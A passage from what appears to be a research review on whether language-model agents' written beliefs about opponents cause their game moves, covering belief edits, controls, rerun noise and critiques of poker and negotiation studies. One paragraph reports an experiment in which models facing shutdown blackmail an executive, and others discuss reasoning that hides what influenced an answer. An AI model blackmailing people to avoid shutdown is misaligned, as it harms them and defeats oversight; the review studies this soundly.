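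They suspect that the large prize tempts people to choose up before they have thought about their partner, and that having to estimate a probability carefully weakens this temptation. If so, asking for beliefs should matter most when a player's first impulse conflicts with her considered judgement. Something similar may have happened when GPT-4 began to alternate in the Battle of the Sexes after Akata and colleagues made it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, though a language model may respond to such a request for different reasons.

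Nyarko and Schotter, by contrast, found no sign that asking people for their beliefs changed how they played. Their players faced the same opponent for 60 rounds in a game with two moves to choose from and much more even payoffs. Of these players, 28 stated a belief before every move and 26 never did. About 75% of moves were best responses to the stated belief, while about 55% were best responses to a simple forecast from the opponent's past moves.

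Results are just as mixed in other studies of whether asking people for their beliefs changes how they play. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects. Rey-Biel found none, but he notes that his test was weak because the groups were small. Hoffmann (2014), in *The Effect of Belief Elicitation Game Play*, found that people asked for beliefs played the game-theoretic solution more often in games that they could solve by ruling out bad moves. Schotter and Trevino also compare three experiments in which people contributed to a shared pot. Asking for beliefs lowered contributions in one, raised them in another and had no significant effect in the third.

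These effects make it harder to measure whether people's moves are consistent with their beliefs. If asking people to state their beliefs makes them think about their opponent, the researcher may find a strong link between belief and move that wouldn't exist if nobody had asked.

### Changing a belief at random

A best-response rate can't show whether beliefs cause moves, in people or in language models. In the trust game, which Mannekote and colleagues' role-playing models also played, the first player may send more money because she expects more back. But a generous player may send more whatever she expects back, and also expect more because she assumes others are as generous as she is. Some players may decide how much to send and then state a belief that justifies it.

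Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, got around this by randomly changing the amount sent back. They told only the first player about the change, so it gave her a new reason to expect more or less money but couldn't affect the second player's behaviour. Economists call a random change like this an *instrumental variable*. The reasoning goes as follows, with invented numbers:

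1. Chance decides who gets good news about the amount returned. Generous players are no more likely to get it than selfish ones.
2. The players with good news expect 2 points more back, on average, than the others. Since chance decided who got the news, the news must have caused the difference.
3. The same players send 1 point more on average. The news must have caused this difference too.
4. Dividing 1 by 2 gives the effect of the belief, which is half a point more sent for each extra point expected.

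The last step assumes that the news changes how much a player sends only by changing how much they expect to get back. The answer would be wrong if, for example, good news also put people in a generous mood.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that beliefs had a statistically significant effect on the amounts people sent, and concluded that beliefs play a causal role. The effect was about as large as the ordinary association between stated beliefs and amounts sent. That association could overstate the effect because generosity influences both, or understate it because people report their beliefs with some error. Since the two estimates are similar, these biases are either small here or roughly cancel out.

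### What the comparison says about language models

People often fail to best-respond to their stated beliefs, so this failure isn't unique to language models. Qwen2.5-14B's rate of 62% in Leduc poker would not stand out among the human results, although rates from different games are hard to compare. A newer model may be more consistent than people in some games. In a short test of hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 always best-responded to its predictions, while Manski and Neri found that people did so 89% of the time in a game of this kind.

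The trust game also shows that beliefs can affect people's moves, even though people in similar experiments often make moves that don't match their stated beliefs. But it can't show that a language model's written predictions affect its moves. The random news changed what people believed, and their statements only measured the change. The same news in a language model's prompt could affect its move directly, whatever prediction the model wrote down.

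## How can editing a stated belief show whether it matters?

The experimenters in the trust game could only change people's beliefs indirectly, by giving them news. A language model's stated belief is easier to change because it is part of the text the model reads before it chooses. A researcher can stop an agent just after it writes that the probability of cooperation is 0.6, change the number to 0.2, and let the agent continue. This is a *belief edit*, which changes the stated belief and keeps the rest of the input the same.

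### Setting a belief instead of observing it

In the earlier game, A earns 6 if the partner cooperates and nothing otherwise, while B always earns 2. Suppose an agent plays A in 90% of the decisions where it wrote down a high chance of cooperation, and in 20% of those where it wrote down a low one. The history of play could account for this entire gap of 70 percentage points, since the agent mostly writes down a high chance when its partner has been cooperating.

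The researcher can avoid this problem by taking a single history and writing in a high belief in some runs and a low one in others. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do" marks a variable that someone has set from outside. The effect of the belief edit is then:

P(A | do(belief = high)) − P(A | do(belief = low))

The first term is the probability that the agent plays A after the researcher writes in the high belief, and the second is the probability that it plays A after the low belief, with the same history. If the agent ignores the written belief, the two probabilities are equal and the effect is zero, however much they differed in ordinary play. If the agent always plays the best response to the written belief, and the two beliefs are 0.6 and 0.2, the effect is 1.

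### The procedure

1. Record a decision, including the full input, everything the agent wrote and its move.
2. Cut the agent's text off right after the stated belief. Later sentences, such as "A is worth 3.6 points", would give the old belief away.
3. Change the belief and keep the wording around it. If the agent stated the belief more than once, change every copy.
4. Let the model continue until it chooses a move.
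5. Do this many times with the original belief and many times with the edited one, and compare how often the agent plays A.
6. Repeat with other histories, since a thousand runs on one history say little about the rest.

In the fourth step, the researcher can make the agent move immediately or let it keep reasoning, and the two methods can give different answers. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared them on hard mathematics problems, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and 100 runs for each sentence. When the model had to answer immediately after a sentence, calculations seemed to matter most. When it could keep reasoning, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more, because they influence the answer through the sentences that follow. In the game, an agent that has to move immediately can't first work out that A is now worth only 1.2,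 so the researcher might miss a real effect. But an agent that keeps writing may replace the edited belief with a new one, so it makes sense to try both methods.

Editing a stated belief is more complicated with reasoning models, which think at length before writing a shorter explanation. Fu and colleagues treat the two as separate. If a researcher edits only the explanation, the thinking above it will still contain the original forecast and perhaps the move.

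The payoffs determine which edits should matter:

| Belief in the text | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (original) | 3.6 | 2 | A |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2 | A |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 | B |

Changing the stated belief from 0.6 to 0.4 should not change the move, because both are above the threshold of 1/3. Changing it to 0.2 should switch the move. If the agent abandons A after both edits, it may dislike risk and have a higher threshold of its own, or it may just be reacting to the lower number. The researcher can distinguish these explanations by trying many beliefs between 0 and 1. An agent with a threshold will switch at about the same probability each time, and that probability will shift when the payoffs change.

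### Earlier tests on reasoning text

Belief edits come from research on whether a model's reasoning text is *faithful*, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models questions containing text that suggested a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their reasoning never mentioned it. This shows that reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer. It doesn't show whether the reasoning itself had any influence, because the researchers changed only the question.

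In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted a mistake into it, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots. If the answer survives cuts and mistakes, the model probably reached it without the reasoning. If dots help as much as words, the model is benefiting from the extra computation, not from what it wrote. If rewording removes the benefit, the exact phrasing must have carried some hidden information.

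The dots didn't help and the rewording did little harm, so the content of the reasoning seems to have improved the answers. But its influence varied a lot between tasks. The model's answers with the full reasoning and without it differed more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The model could answer at least 82% of those science questions without writing any reasoning.

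A more recent experiment, in *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to editing a belief. It uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into the final answer, so each edit to the intermediate result implies exactly one correct answer. In one task, the model marks six to eight statements about a student's chemistry answer as true or false, and the marks determine the grade. In another, it writes down the values of a program's variables step by step and then gives the program's output.

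The largest of the 12 models tested, Qwen3-235B, gave a grade that matched its own marks 83% of the time and matched the edited marks equally often. On the programs, its output matched its own steps 74% of the time but the edited steps 17% of the time. The model could probably work out the output directly from the code, which was still in its input. An agent that can see the history of a game is in a similar position, so we can't predict from a high rate of belief-action consistency how it will respond to an edit.

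When Somov and colleagues had an external tool apply the rule, most of this problem disappeared. Scaffold designers could do the same in a game by having a program calculate the best response to the agent's stated belief.

### Why counting changed moves is misleading

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different moves. Suppose an agent plays A in 80% of runs on exactly the same input. Two runs will differ if the first gives A and the second B, or the other way round:

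0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

*Rerun noise* is how often the move changes when a researcher runs the same input again, and here it is 32%. So even if editing the belief had no effect, 32% of the moves would still change.

Subtracting the noise from the change rate doesn't solve the problem. If the agent plays A with probability p before the edit and q after it, the change rate is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. With p at 0.8, this gives:

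| Share of A after the edit | Real effect | Moves that change |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 32% |
| 60% | 20 points down | 44% |
| 100% | 20 points up | 20% |

The last edit has as large an effect as the second, yet fewer moves change than with no edit. If an agent plays A half the time, 50% of its moves change whatever the edit does. Researchers should therefore compare the share of A before and after the edit, and use the change rate only as a rough guide.

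This comparison takes many runs. If an agent plays A about 80% of the time, chance alone can easily make its share of A moves differ by up to 11 percentage points between the two versions with 100 runs of each. With 1,000 runs of each, that falls to about 3.5 points.

Somov and colleagues avoided most of the noise by making their models always choose the most likely next word, but with this method a researcher sees only whether the top answer has changed. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that a drop in an answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change, even though the top answer stays the same.

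### Controls

Even when an edit changes the share of A, something other than the new belief may be responsible. Each of these controls helps rule out a different explanation:

| Control | What the researcher does | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | Runs the original text again | The moves vary at random |
| Neutral text | Inserts a sentence of similar length that says nothing about the partner | Any interruption changes the move |
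| Paraphrase | States the same belief in other words | The agent is sensitive to wording |
| Shuffled belief | Inserts a belief that the agent wrote in a different decision | Any belief in this format would have the same effect |
| Opposite edits | Raises the belief in some runs and lowers it in others | Edits push the agent towards one move regardless of content |
| No named action | Describes only what the partner will do | The agent copies a move from the text |

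Yang and colleagues show how much a comparison with paraphrases can matter. In 919 medical cases, switching the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time. Only rewording a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Without that comparison, the first figure could look like evidence of bias. The researchers still found a small but clear gender bias when they had models guess people's occupations from short biographies.

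They also recommend that the paraphrase and the edit change a similar number of words, because larger changes tend to disturb the model more. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found that paraphrases of the reasoning changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as replacing a single word with its opposite, but the paraphrases also rewrote much more of the text. Paraphrasing can also remove useful words. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found that it removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait", and made models less accurate. Both problems are easier to avoid when paraphrasing a stated belief, since "a 60% chance" and "a probability of 0.6" mean the same thing and are about equally short.

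*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats rewording that preserves meaning as a placebo. Its test has an original task, a version with one value changed, and a reworded version. A program computes the correct answer to each.

Shuffled beliefs can test whether accurate beliefs help. Suppose an agent finds the best move 55% of the time with no belief in its text, 75% with a correct belief, and 70% with a belief from another decision. Adding the correct belief raises the rate by 20 points, but only 5 of those points are the *content-specific effect*, which is the difference between a correct belief and a wrong or shuffled one in the same format. The other 15 come from having any belief in the text. Xie and colleagues compared true with shuffled beliefs for one of the models they trained.

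Researchers can check the direction of the effect by editing the belief both ways. Raising it should make A more common, and lowering it should make A less common. The two effects may differ in size. Somov and colleagues' models were more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error, so researchers should test both kinds.

How much a belief edit changes an agent's move also depends on how undecided the agent was. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested how eleven frontier models respond when someone disagrees with them, and the effects were several times larger on questions where the model was already close to changing its answer. Two agents could therefore respond differently to the same edit just because one was already closer to choosing another move.

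A researcher who edits a belief can easily make the mistake of naming an action in it. If the inserted text is "the partner will refuse, so B is safer", the agent may play B only because it read that B is safer. Naming an action is hard to avoid in hide-and-seek, since both players choose between the same places. A seeker who reads "the opponent will go left" can make the correct move by repeating "left". Testing the same agent as the hider would show whether it is only repeating the word, because a hider who reads that sentence should go right.

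### Varying the history and the text separately

Editing a stated belief measures how much the text influences the agent's move, but not how much the history influences it by other routes. To measure both, a researcher can combine each of two histories with each of two beliefs. The invented percentages below give the share of runs in which the agent plays A.

| History | Text puts cooperation at 0.9 | Text puts cooperation at 0.1 |
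|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperated in 9 of 10 rounds | 90% | 60% |
| Partner cooperated in 1 of 10 rounds | 50% | 20% |

Changing the text while keeping the history the same changes the share of A by 30 points in either row. Changing the history while keeping the text the same changes it by 40 points in either column, so much of the history's influence on the move does not go through the written belief. In ordinary play the history and the text change together, from the top left of the table to the bottom right. The share of A then falls by 70 points, and an observer might wrongly attribute the whole fall to the belief.

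If the history affected the move only through the text, the two rows would be identical. If the text were only a justification, or only shared a common cause with the move, the two columns would be identical. This design can't separate the last two possibilities, because the text has no effect in either. If both the history and the text affected the move, the table would look like the one above. An agent that always plays A would have 100% in every cell.

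The numbers won't always add up this neatly. If the bottom-left cell were 80%, the text would make a 30-point difference after a cooperative history and a 60-point difference after an uncooperative one. No single number would then describe how much of the total goes through the text, so the researcher should report all four cells.

A large direct effect also doesn't mean that the agent ignores its partner. The agent may form a belief about the partner from the history and never write it down.

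In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) separated the two routes in a similar way outside games. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked out 40 cases where the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, a few sentences at a time. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the reasoning, and the increase was mostly gradual. The hint had influenced the reasoning, which then influenced the answer even without the hint.

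Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also found that reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. They argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Similarly, an agent's written opponent model might influence its move even if it omits something else that influenced that move.

### When the edit contradicts the history

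An experimenter might edit an agent's stated belief to put the chance of cooperation at 0.2 when the agent has just seen its partner cooperate in six of ten rounds. If the agent ignores the edit, its stated beliefs might never affect its moves, or it might have rejected this one because it conflicts with those rounds.

The same ambiguity affects *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026), which applied this kind of edit to a GPT-4o agent. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the agent's first reasoning step, let the agent continue, and had another model rate how similar the new answer was to the old one. On science questions, the agent gave essentially the same answer 96% of the time. In one case, it had to start from the premise that humans don't cause climate change but still reached its original conclusion. On mathematics questions, the answer stayed the same only 20% of the time.

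Khanzadeh calls this "Reasoning Theater" and concludes that the reasoning text does not produce the answers to factual questions, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it in later steps, as a careful reasoner would with a false premise. The paper also describes a set of 500 questions but reports audits of only 30 reasoning texts. And it doesn't compare the edited answers with unedited reruns, so some of the changes in the mathematics answers may be noise.

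Von Recum and colleagues inserted false facts, wrong steps and random characters into the correct reasoning of nine other reasoning models, and in most cases the models still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more often. Each problem had a single right answer that the model could work out again from the question. An agent in a game can go back to the game's history in the same way.

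The researcher can make the edit easier to believe by changing the payoffs. If B's payoff is 3 instead of 2, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and lowering the belief from 0.6 to 0.4 is enough to change the best response. Neither belief looks absurd after six cooperations in ten rounds. It also helps to use situations where the history gives little evidence about the opponent, such as the first round against a new partner, and to count how often the agent openly corrects the edited belief.

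### When the agent would never have written the edit

An inserted sentence may also be unlike anything the agent would write. Macar and colleagues tested whether this matters in a scenario where a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the models' reasoning. Sentences the researchers wrote themselves, or took from other models or contexts, had little effect on the blackmail rate. They then had the model being tested write many alternatives at the same point and picked those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

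A language model's next word depends only on the text before it, so the same sentence in the same place has the same effect whether the model or a researcher wrote it. The important difference is probably that sentences the model generates are more likely to fit the reasoning around them.

The same method works for stated beliefs. The researcher lets the agent write its forecast many times from the same starting point, separates the runs with high forecasts from those with low ones, and compares the moves. The history can't explain any difference because it is the same in every run. However, rare forecasts take many runs to collect. If the agent puts the probability of cooperation below 1/3 only once in 500 attempts, collecting 100 such forecasts will take about 50,000 runs.

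Agents might also notice that someone has tampered with their text. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that four open models recognised altered reasoning only slightly more often than chance, even after being warned that it might have been altered. They did better at finding an irrelevant sentence when they knew there was one, succeeding 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. A change to a single number would probably be harder to notice than an irrelevant sentence. But a model may respond differently to odd text without being able to report a problem. The leading closed models could also be better at detection, but the researchers couldn't test them because users can't write the start of these models' reasoning.

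Deleting a belief causes a different problem, because the agent may write it again. Macar and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite its reasoning until the idea no longer came back. In the blackmail scenario, statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision. Statements of a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect. An agent that loses the sentence "the partner will probably cooperate" can easily work it out again from the history, so deleting it once may make it look less important than it is.

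### When the agent treats the belief as an instruction

Finally, the agent may just be following instructions, which is also a risk with scaffolds that tell it to plan around a given prediction. A model's response to a text can also depend on who it is told wrote the text. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models arguments for wrong answers to questions the models had answered correctly. The models changed their answers more often when told that the argument was their own, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by up to 18.7. A belief in the agent's own text may therefore have a different effect from the same belief in the prompt, so researchers should test both.

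Researchers can detect instruction-following by reversing the payoffs, for example so that A yields 6 only if the partner refuses. The same sentence, "the partner will probably cooperate", should now lead the agent to play B. An agent that takes the sentence as a cue to play A, or to be cooperative itself, will keep playing A. Researchers can also tell the agent that the number was picked at random. The agent should then go back to relying on the history.

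An agent that passes these tests can use a belief someone gives it, but it may still ignore the beliefs it writes for itself in ordinary play. The most informative edits therefore keep the agent's own wording and use probabilities it could plausibly have written.

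## What happened when researchers edited or replaced the opponent model?

Few researchers have changed an agent's opponent model and checked what happened to its moves. The effects they found range from almost nothing to very large. In a negotiation study, giving agents deliberately wrong beliefs changed 1.8% of their moves. In a guessing game, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in two-thirds of decisions on its own and in almost all of them when given true beliefs. The appendix to a large poker experiment supports only a very small effect, although the experiment seemed to show a clear one.

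### Changing one number in a poker profile

In *TriEx*, Wang and colleagues had six models from 2025 play Texas Hold'em against each other and against five scripted players with fixed styles. Each agent kept a record of its beliefs about each opponent, which makes those beliefs easy to edit. The record scored the opponent from 0 to 1 on five traits: aggressiveness, risk tolerance, how often they bluff, how readily they call, and how often they stay in until the cards are shown.

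All six models' scores ranked the five scripted players' aggressiveness in roughly the order that the players' betting suggested, with rank correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 in absolute value. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the researchers picked the best-matching betting statistic for each model.

Wang and colleagues then took recorded decisions, changed one trait in the profile, and had the agent decide again. They edited either aggressiveness or risk tolerance. Adding a fixed amount could push a score above 1, so they converted the score to log-odds, added or subtracted 2.5, and converted it back. For a score of 0.5, the upward edit works like this:

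- Log-odds of 0.5: ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0
- After the edit: 0 + 2.5 = 2.5
- Converted back: 1 / (1 + e^−2.5) = 0.92

The downward edit lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.08. The scaffold normally lets a score move by at most 0.05 after each hand, so an agent would need at least nine hands to get from 0.5 to either 0.08 or 0.92 by itself.

On average, the move changed in 26% of decisions after an edit to aggressiveness and in 27% after an edit to risk tolerance. The researchers also report "directional consistency", or agreement with the direction the edit should have pushed the agent, of 0.89 and 0.88 respectively. They conclude that the agents' beliefs about opponents causally affect their decisions, and that random variation between reruns can't by itself explain the changes.

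### Plain reruns change almost as many moves

For aggressiveness, Wang and colleagues also measured the noise by rerunning the decisions with and without the edit, 50 times for each model and direction. The table shows how often the new move differed from the recorded one.

| Model | Score lowered | Plain rerun | Score raised | Plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.2% | 28.4% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
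| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.6% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.2% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Grok 3 mini | 26.5% | 25.4% | 26.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.3% | 28.5% | 31.9% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.6% | 27.5% | 26.9% | 27.2% |

On average, 25.3% of moves changed when the opponent model was edited, and 24.6% changed in plain reruns without the edit. In four of the twelve comparisons, more moves changed in the plain reruns than in the edited ones. Only Llama 4 Maverick had a gap of about 3 points in both directions, which is more than the variation between its runs would explain.

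As in the earlier example, an edit can matter even when the change rate stays the same. Shifts in the shares of folds, calls and raises, which the appendix also lists, are a better guide. Agents that fold less when an opponent looks more aggressive should fold more when it looks less aggressive, but mostly they didn't. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded 5.0 percentage points less often after the researchers raised the aggressiveness in its opponent model, and 4.8 points less often after they lowered it.

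The appendix allows 33 such comparisons across both traits. In 21 of them the opposite edits moved the share in the same direction, in 9 they moved it in opposite directions, and in 3 one of the edits had no effect. This count excludes GPT-4.1 mini's results for aggressiveness because the row for the upward edit must contain a mistake. Its three changes in share should add up to zero but add up to 3.4 points, and its change rate is 0.16% in one table and 22.4% in another.

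When opposite edits have the same effect, something they share is probably the cause. The appendix measures each shift from the recorded game, so any other difference between the recorded games and the reruns would appear in both rows. Comparing the upward edit directly with the downward one cancels that difference. In all five models with usable figures, agents facing a supposedly aggressive opponent raised slightly more often (by an average of 0.9 points) and called slightly less often (by 1.2 points) than agents facing a supposedly timid one. That may be a real effect, but it is tiny for an edit that can change a score from 0.08 to 0.92. Risk tolerance shows no such pattern.

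### What a consistency of 0.89 could mean

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that moves change at similar rates whether they rerun the agent with an edited opponent model or with the original. They argue that noise would not shift moves in any particular direction, whereas the edited runs shifted them in the direction the edit implied. Their causal conclusion therefore depends heavily on directional consistency, but they give no formula for it and don't list which action each edit should make more common.

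One possible definition would produce almost the same figure with no effect at all. Suppose that a move counts as consistent if it stays the same, and that the 26% of moves that change do so at random, half of them in the expected direction:

0.74 + 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.87

The consistency that random changes would produce is calculated here from the published change rates, and Wang and colleagues do not report it. It is close to their 0.89 and also fits the differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the fewest moves and has the highest consistency, at 0.92 to 0.94. Llama 4 Maverick changed 40% of its moves after edits to risk tolerance, so random changes would give it about 0.80. Its reported scores are 0.78 and 0.82.

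Across all the models, the reported scores are about 2 points higher than random changes would produce. Under the definition used here, about 58% of the changed moves went in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance.

The figure would be much more impressive if it covered only the moves that changed, but then about 23% of all decisions would have shifted in the expected direction and 3% in the other. If the expected direction was the same in every hand, such as towards bolder play, the share of folds or raises would have to change by at least 8 points. The largest change in any share is 5.6 points. The shifts could cancel out if the expected direction depended on the agent's cards, but the paper doesn't describe such a rule.

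### What the poker test could have missed

These numbers don't show that the agents ignored their profiles. Wang and colleagues changed only the aggressiveness score and left all the wording alone so that rephrasing couldn't cause the effect. But each profile also has a one-sentence summary of the opponent's style, so an agent might have read an aggressiveness score of 0.92 next to a description of a cautious player and sensibly believed the description. The other four scores, including the one for bluffing, also stayed the same. An edit that changed the whole profile would be a stronger test.

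Many poker decisions also don't depend on how aggressive the opponent is. Suppose the pot holds $100 and an opponent bets $50 on the last round. Calling costs $50 and could win $150, so it pays if the agent wins more than 25% of the time. If its hand can beat only a bluff, the agent should fold against an opponent who bluffs 10% of the time in this spot and call against one who bluffs 40% of the time. With an excellent hand, it should stay in against both. An average over all hands could hide a strong effect in the few where the profile matters, so testing those hands separately would help.

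However, the prompt includes an instruction to use the profiles, "especially when deciding between folding, calling, value betting, or bluffing", which makes a small effect more surprising.

### Giving an agent the opponent's true belief

In poker nobody knows the correct aggressiveness score, so researchers can't easily replace a mistaken profile with a true one. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by using computer programs as opponents in repeated hide-and-seek. As before, the seeker wins a point for a match and loses one otherwise, and the hider scores the opposite.

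The simplest of these programs learns how often the agent chooses each place. The next simplest models the agent as such a learner and tries to predict its choices. A third allows for the agent being either kind of player. In every round, the researchers can read the exact probability the program assigns to the agent choosing the first place, and the exact probability that the program will choose that place itself.

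The researchers used six recorded ten-round matches, one for each combination of role and opponent. They left out the first round of each, which left 54 decisions. For each decision, they gave GPT-5.4 a value for what the opponent expected it to do, then asked it to forecast the opponent's choice and make its own choice. The value was GPT-5.4's own estimate, the true value, or a shuffled value taken from a different match.

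GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of the 54 decisions (66.7%) with its own estimates and in 52 (96.3%) with the true beliefs. The average squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.043 to 0.015 with the true beliefs.

Its expected regret fell by 0.187 points per decision (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.270). For scale, if a hider goes left with probability 0.7, a seeker can expect 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points from going left and −0.4 from going right, so going right has an expected regret of 0.8 points.

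True beliefs reduced regret by 0.296 points compared with shuffled ones (interval 0.197 to 0.391), an even larger reduction than when compared with GPT-5.4's own estimates. The difference between the two reductions suggests that shuffled beliefs left GPT-5.4 about 0.11 points per decision worse off than its own estimates did. The content of the beliefs, not just their presence in the prompt, therefore affected its choices, and the wrong content seems to have misled it.

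GPT-5.4 mainly struggled here to form the belief. In 24 other matches, its reports of what the opponent expected were less accurate (average squared error 0.027) than answering 0.5 every time (0.013). But when the researchers gave it the opponent's exact rules, its forecasts were almost perfect in 52 of 54 cases. Llama 3 70B, by contrast, often played badly in the simple games described earlier even after being told what its partner was about to do.

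Xie and colleagues point out that an agent could exploit a supplied belief with a simple rule, which in this game is to do the opposite of what the opponent expects. If the opponent expects the agent to go left, an opponent that is seeking will go left to catch it, and one that is hiding will go right to avoid it. The agent should go right in both cases. It doesn't need to understand how the opponent learns, or even predict what the opponent will do.

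The experiment also can't show whether GPT-5.4 relies on beliefs it writes for itself during play, because the researchers put the belief in the prompt. The decisions came from recorded matches, so the opponent couldn't adapt to the agent's new choices.

### Changing moves without improving them

In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted the belief into the agent's own answer, which had a field for what the opponent believed. They filled in that field with a true or shuffled value and let the agent write the rest. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, after some extra training on this game.

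The final move differed between the two versions in 62 of 600 decisions (10.3%), but the model chose the best action equally often with both. In a game with two actions, every changed move either corrects a mistake or creates one, so the true beliefs must have corrected about as many mistakes as they created. They also did not clearly improve forecasts. The average reduction in squared error was 0.0024, with an interval from −0.0012 to 0.0063.

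The model was therefore sensitive to the belief field but did not make good use of its contents. Swapping the beliefs changed 10.3% of moves, but that figure alone does not show that the model was reasoning from its beliefs. It may have reacted to the number in the field without working out which choice that number favoured. Some of the changes could also be rerun noise, since the researchers did not report alongside the figure how often moves changed when the beliefs stayed the same. The test also did not include a version with an irrelevant number in the field, which would have shown how much any number affects the move.

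The shuffled beliefs in this test were sometimes close to the true ones, and almost identical in 32 of the 600 decisions. That makes a benefit harder to detect. The two experiments also used different models and put the belief in different places, so they can't show whether GPT-5.4 did better because it is more capable or because the belief was in its prompt.

### Accurate beliefs that the agent doesn't use

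An agent can also write accurate beliefs that have almost no effect on its moves. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) reports an example in which a student language model learned to imitate a teacher program. The teacher calculates a *posterior*, the probabilities it assigns to hidden facts after seeing the evidence, and uses it to score possible actions. The student learned to write down both the posterior and the action.

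The researchers replaced the student's posterior with either a correct one or a deliberately wrong one, then let the student generate its action and message. Each type of replacement changed the action in fewer than 2% of turns. The student's own posteriors were well calibrated, so poor quality doesn't explain why they had so little effect on its actions.

This looks like the common-cause structure described at the beginning of this report, in which the conversation so far separately shapes what the student believes and what it does. The student learned by copying a teacher whose actions followed from its beliefs, but nothing in the training required the student's actions to follow from its own.

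The 1.8% figure for wrong beliefs would be easier to interpret alongside how often the teacher changed its action when given the same wrong posteriors. If the teacher did so in half of the turns, the student would be ignoring important information, but if it did so in only 3%, the wrong beliefs would rarely have mattered.

Researchers have also edited a model's internal beliefs instead of its written ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) steered models' activations towards a different belief about the opponent in repeated matrix games. This moved the models' strategies closer to the intended ones in about 70% of trials.

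### Better information about the other side in negotiations

Other negotiation researchers gave the agent better information about the other side instead of editing its text. These experiments test whether agents can benefit from a good opponent model, but they can't separate the effect of what the agents write from the effect of the new information in the prompt.

In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents bargained over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. The simulated party had a secret limit on the price it would accept, a level of urgency, and a friendly, neutral or aggressive stance. The researchers knew exactly how it behaved, so they could calculate the best possible posterior at each round and give it to the agent. In another condition, they told the agent the hidden facts.

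The researchers compared the agents with a reference program that calculates a near-best strategy. The table shows how much of the gap between the agents and the program each kind of information closed.

| Model | Exact probabilities | Further gain from the true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% |

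Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the exact probabilities, but once it knew the facts it did better than the reference program, which works with rounded values. Some of this difference is expected, because knowing an opponent's limit is more useful than having a good guess about it. But the exact probabilities were the best guess available, and the stronger models still benefited only modestly or not at all. GPT-4o mini, a much older model, benefited little even from the facts, so its main problem was deciding what to do.

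These percentages measure profit. An agent that gained 1% may have ignored the probabilities, or it may have changed many of its offers in ways that helped about as often as they hurt. The Qwen2.5-7B test showed that these are different results. Only a count of changed offers could distinguish them.

Models with more accurate beliefs didn't always get better deals either. Of the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about the other side, but eight others bargained more profitably.

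Information about the other side can even make an agent worse off. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car sale in which the buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. Qwen3-235B played both sides, negotiating ten terms, including the price, the model of car and the warranty. Each condition had 100 negotiations. Scores run from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for an ideal deal.

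| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

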